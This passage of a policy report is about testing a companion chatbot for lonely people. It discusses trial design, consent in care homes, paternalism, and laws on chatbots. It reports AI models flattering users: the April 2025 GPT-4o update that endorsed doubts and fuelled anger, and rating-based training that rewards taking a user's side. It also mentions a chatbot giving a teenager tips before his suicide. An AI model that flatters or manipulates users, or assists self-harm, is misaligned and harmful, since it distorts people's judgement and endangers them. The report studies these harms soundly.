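2. People who want to keep Wren may do so for another year, and the company puts the money for this aside before the trial starts.
3. People who give it up can do so gradually over four weeks. A person phones them after one week and again after four. The weekly calls also taper off instead of stopping.
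4. If the committee stops the trial or the company closes, the paid callers contact everyone with a Wren within days.

The month 14 questionnaire will identify participants who are struggling, but it can't measure the average effect of losing Wren, because participants chose whether to keep it.

### The same trial in care homes

If the council also wanted to test Wren in care homes, it would have to randomise whole homes, as the PARO trial did. Residents of one home have the same staff, food and activities, so their scores tend to be alike, and a fifteenth resident from the same home adds less information than a resident from a new one. *Effectiveness of a structured education reminiscence-based programme for staff*, a trial plan from Ireland, gives the usual correction:

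multiply the sample by 1 + (residents per home − 1) × correlation within homes

With 15 residents per home and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7, so each group needs 2,278 people instead of 1,340, from about 152 homes. With five residents per home, the multiplier is only 1.2, so each group needs fewer people (1,608) but more homes (322).

McDermid, Henley and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the iWHELD digital person‐centered care program on quality of life*, assumed a correlation of 0.05 and recruited about five residents from each of 149 British homes. Their training was online, so adding a home cost little. For a device that someone has to install and repair, fewer, larger homes would make more sense.

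The correlation is uncertain. In *Non-pharmacological, psychosocial MAKS-s intervention for people with severe dementia in nursing homes*, it was 0.02 for everyday abilities, 0.08 for behavioural symptoms and 0.14 for quality of life. With 15 residents per home, those figures give multipliers of about 1.3, 2.1 and 3.0. A trial that assumed a correlation of 0.05 and chose quality of life as its primary outcome could be little more than half the necessary size.

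The weekly calls create a milder version of the problem, because ten people share each caller. Mountain and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.04 between the scores of people in the same telephone group. If the same correlation holds for people who share a caller here, the smallest difference the main trial can reliably detect between Wren and the calls rises from 0.10 to about 0.11 SD.

Many residents will have dementia. McDermid and colleagues sought consent from residents who had the mental capacity to give it, and from the next of kin or a legal representative for the others. In a Finnish trial reported in *The effect of educational intervention on use of psychotropics*, the closest relative or other proxy gave written consent if a resident scored below 20 out of 30 on a memory and thinking test. Someone who scores 18 may still be able to decide whether she wants a talking device in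 her room, so although a fixed score is easy to apply, it is fairer to explain Wren to each resident and check whether they understand. A relative's consent also doesn't settle the matter for the whole year, and if a resident keeps pushing Wren away, staff should remove it.

The 20-item loneliness scale won't work for most of these residents. McDermid and colleagues used a staff member's rating of each resident's overall quality of life, and found a benefit of 0.15 SD. The researchers who did the interviews didn't know which homes had received the training, but the staff who gave the ratings could have known and may have hoped to see an improvement.

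*Dementia in residential care*, an Australian trial plan, uses both the resident's own answers and an interview with a carer. The Wren trial should do the same and report the two separately. It should also have someone from outside the home observe residents while Wren is switched off.

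## Deciding what to do when users like a product that does not help them

Suppose the Wren trial finds that owners are content with the device but that it makes no worthwhile difference to their loneliness. That result can justify different decisions by the company, the council and a regulator. The company still has customers who want the device, and the council still has lonely residents and a limited budget. A regulator may have to decide what the company can say in its advertisements.

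A care commissioner buys care on behalf of a council or health service. In the table below, "unchanged" means the trial ruled out any meaningful benefit or harm. If the result is undecided, the council could buy a few devices for a fixed period and collect more data.

| Approval | Welfare | Developer | Care commissioner | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Better | Keep selling it and check that the benefit lasts | Buy it if it does more good than a visit or call at the same price | Check that advertisements match the evidence |
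| High | Unchanged | Sell it as entertainment and drop any health claims | Leave people to buy it for themselves | Act against claims that it treats loneliness |
| High | Worse | Find the feature that does the harm and change it | Stop offering it to new people and taper existing users off it | Require a warning or a fix, and restrict sales if the harm is serious |
| Low | Better | Find out what people dislike, without removing what helps | Offer it with support and let people refuse | Leave it alone |
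| Low | Unchanged | Redesign it or drop it | Don't buy it | Leave it alone |
| Low | Worse | Withdraw it | End the contract | Check on people who can't leave, such as care home residents |

Companies can easily miss products that people dislike but benefit from. In the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but those who used the neutral one were more satisfied with their social lives. A company that kept only the preferred chatbot would have dropped the neutral one.

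The decision also depends on how much worse off users are. A rise in suicide attempts is reason to stop sales the same day, but a 0.03 SD rise in loneliness does not justify taking a device away from someone who enjoys it. If Wren helps housebound people but keeps others from going to a lunch club, the council could offer it only to those who are housebound.

### The case for leaving adults alone

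Joan might object that this is nobody else's business. She also watches quiz shows and reads crime novels, and nobody has run a trial to find out whether they make her less lonely. If she enjoys twenty minutes with a chatbot in the evening, a council officer who takes it away because of her loneliness score is treating her like a child.

Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and there is a case against it even if chatbots do some harm. Adults are allowed to smoke, gamble and stay in unsatisfying relationships. A trial's average result may also be wrong for a particular user, who knows things about her own life that no questionnaire covers. And company can be worth having for its own sake, as dinner with a friend is, whether or not it lowers a person's score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale.

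Some critics reply that lonely people can't choose freely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill, quotes Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, who ask whether people can "meaningfully consent" to a relationship with an AI when many have no alternative. Taking the chatbot away would leave Joan with nothing, so a better response is to offer her something else as well, such as a weekly phone call, and see which she prefers.

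### When a preference should count for less

A preference deserves more weight when the person knows what they are choosing, and users of flattering chatbots often don't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Participants judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI equally objective, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, said users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

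Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't solve this. In one of the experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply labelled as from a person or an AI. The label made no clear difference to how much the flattery swayed them. A more useful label would describe the product's effects, such as "In a year-long trial, people with Wren were as lonely as people without it." If Joan reads that and still wants a Wren, there is very little reason to override her.

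After six months, an evaluator can ask users whether they are glad they started using the product and whether they use it more than they would like. The evaluator can also ask them again, after a break from the product, how much money it is worth to them. If many users regret starting, the company can't defend the product by saying that it gives users what they want. A lack of regret is weaker evidence, because people can be wrong about whether something helped them. Two thirds of the men who answered McCord's questionnaire thought the befriending programme had helped them, but men who had been in the programme did worse on several outcomes than the control group.

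The product can also affect people who never chose to use it. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. If Joan has fallen out with her sister and discusses it with a sycophantic chatbot, her sister may never get an apology.

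This evidence is limited because the researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they apologised or how the relationship fared. Everyone also talked to a chatbot, so the non-sycophantic one may have caused part of the gap by persuading people that they were wrong. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and found that one sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Harm to others is therefore plausible, but its size seems to depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with.

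The objection about paternalism is weakest when someone other than the user pays. Suppose Wren costs £300 per person per year and a caller earns £15 an hour. For £150,000, the council could fund Wren for 500 people for a year, or weekly half-hour calls to about 385 people. If it refuses to fund Wren, it is choosing to pay for those calls rather than for entertainment, and people remain free to buy the device themselves. The objection is also weaker when the company sells Wren as a treatment for loneliness, because it is then fair to judge Wren by whether its users become less lonely.

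An adult who knows the evidence and spends her own money should be free to use a product that doesn't help her, unless the harm is serious or falls on others. Someone with dementia may not be able to understand the evidence, so her carers have to rely on how she responds to the device and how she is the rest of the time. There is a case against overly strict limits even for teenagers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict chatbot bill in 2025, partly because it might have amounted to a total ban for minors.

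### How ratings get into the product

Users' opinions of a chatbot help to shape it, whereas the argument about paternalism assumes that a company makes a product and users then decide whether they like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during training, the model writes replies to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on matters such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The developers then adjust the model to make it more likely to write the kinds of reply that scored well.

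The weight on each signal can decide which kind of reply wins. Suppose Joan tells a chatbot about the quarrel with her sister, and it could either take her side or ask how her sister might see things. These scores are invented:

| Reply | Main signal | User-rating signal | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Joan's side | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
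| Asks about her sister's view | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

When ratings count for 10% in training, training favours the reply that asks Joan about her sister. Once they count for more than a third, it favours the reply that takes Joan's side, even though nobody has decided to build a product that flatters its users.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Several of those changes had looked beneficial individually, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

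User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update completely three days later. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

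The OpenAI case shows that a product can get good ratings despite a fault serious enough for the company to withdraw it. It doesn't show that satisfaction and welfare diverged, because OpenAI published no measure of users' welfare.

The problem wasn't limited to one update. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers selected only posts with that verdict, so the human figure is zero by design, and Reddit users may be harsh judges, but 51% is still a lot of reassurance. People also trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality. A developer who trains on such ratings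 would make the model more flattering, which would raise its ratings further.

Asking users how helpful a product is, instead of how engaging it is, can prevent some faults. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 7.4 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful (0.2 points, interval −1.9 to 2.3). These ratings would give a developer a reason to make the chatbot friendlier only if they were selecting for engagement, especially if they looked only at early ratings, which overstated the friendlier chatbot's long-term appeal. But selecting for helpfulness wouldn't prevent flattery, because people in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also found sycophantic conversations more helpful.

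Once a company has trained a chatbot on ratings, high ratings mainly show that the training worked. An evaluator then needs an outcome that the company didn't train on, such as loneliness a month later.

### What developers have said they will measure

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes are sensible, but they check what the chatbot says, not how its users are doing months later, so they could miss a model that isn't sycophantic but takes up time people would have spent with friends.

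Other companies have also acknowledged the risk. The University of San Diego, in a letter about California's 2026 bills, quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, as wanting to discourage "negative patterns" such as emotional dependency. This is a stated intention, and showing whether dependency had fallen would require repeated measurements.

Developers have measured some relevant outcomes in one-off studies, such as the trials by MIT and OpenAI and by Google DeepMind. But a company can't tell from these studies whether its next version is better or worse for people.

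Developers could run a continuous experiment, since a twelve-month trial before every release would be too slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Developers would ask new users for permission, give a random few thousand a plainer version of the chatbot, and survey them and a similar number of ordinary users every month. By the calculation for Wren, about 1,000 people per group at the final survey would be enough to detect a difference of 0.10 SD. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so finding volunteers shouldn't be difficult. The experiment would show whether the features that raise ratings also affect loneliness, but not whether people would be better off without any chatbot.

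### Taking a product away from people who are attached to it

Changing or withdrawing a product can hurt the people who rely on it. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Users wrote that their companions had turned cold or no longer seemed like the same person, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

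OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

The distress was real, but forum posts come mostly from the people who felt most strongly, so they can't show how many users suffered or for how long. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is more informative because every participant answered the same question each week. Participants' sadness that the week's conversations were ending rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Some of the attachment a company measures just before closing a product may therefore come from dread of the ending.

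The longer a company waits to find out whether a companion is harming people, the more of them it will upset by fixing or withdrawing it. The faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted only a few days, so hardly anyone had time to grow fond of it. GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, so users had much longer to become attached to it.

If the chatbot is encouraging self-harm, the company should stop that behaviour immediately, even if users will miss it. For a slower harm, such as users gradually seeing less of their friends, it can close the product to new users first and give existing ones several weeks' notice and a copy of their conversations. It could turn off notifications first and shorten sessions later. If a council supplied the product, a person should start calling users before the chatbot stops, so that they already know the caller by then.

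A company can also test its plan by choosing at random which users lose access in March and which in May. In April, it can compare loneliness and depression in the two groups. If the people who have lost the chatbot are doing much worse, the company can delay the May closure and give everyone more help.

### What the law makes companies measure

Nearly 100 chatbot bills came before American state legislatures in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed by September. All 12 require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer people who mention suicide to crisis services. The comparison mentions no requirement to check whether users become lonelier or more depressed.

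California has gone further than most. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026, and its reporting rules start in July 2027. A second law, SB 1119, adds protections for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. OpenAI supported the law. Most of the law's duties also start in July 2027, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The news organisation CalMatters (2026) hosts the full text.

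| What the company must do | Law | Is it a welfare outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Report how many times a year it referred users to crisis services | SB 243 | No, it counts the company's own actions |
| Report its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | SB 243 | No |
| Use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts | SB 243 | Close to one, but the company doesn't report the results |
| Assess the risk of severe psychological harm to children before releasing a chatbot | Adam's Law | It could include one, but the law doesn't require it |
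| Pay for an independent audit every two years, the first usually by January 2029 | Adam's Law | No, the auditor checks policies and safeguards |
| Test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features | Adam's Law | No, it measures how easy the features are to use |

The number of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. If one company reports 2,000 and another reports 500, the first may have more users, detect more of the people in danger, or have a chatbot that makes people feel worse. Companies don't have to report how many users they have, so readers can't calculate a referral rate. SB 243 also limits the report to the listed items, so a company couldn't use it to publish loneliness scores.

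Adam's Law deals more directly with the features that raise approval. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. These rules may well help, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether children are less lonely as a result. Its definition of psychological harm covers only severe harm, so it probably excludes a small rise in loneliness, even one that affects a million children.

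Most adults get none of these protections. But a company that doesn't establish its users' ages must apply the children's rules to everyone, so it may have to cut off Joan's evening chats after an hour, though nobody is required to ask how she is.

A business coalition argues in CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) that defining harm is one of the hardest parts of such a law. That is a fair point, and a rule about welfare would have to specify the questions, the survey dates and the smallest change that matters. It could require large companies to ask a random sample of new users the three loneliness questions when they join and again six months later. The follow-up would have to include people who had stopped using the product, and the company would have to publish how many people didn't answer. The rule should also require a randomly chosen comparison group, such as users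 given the plainer version.
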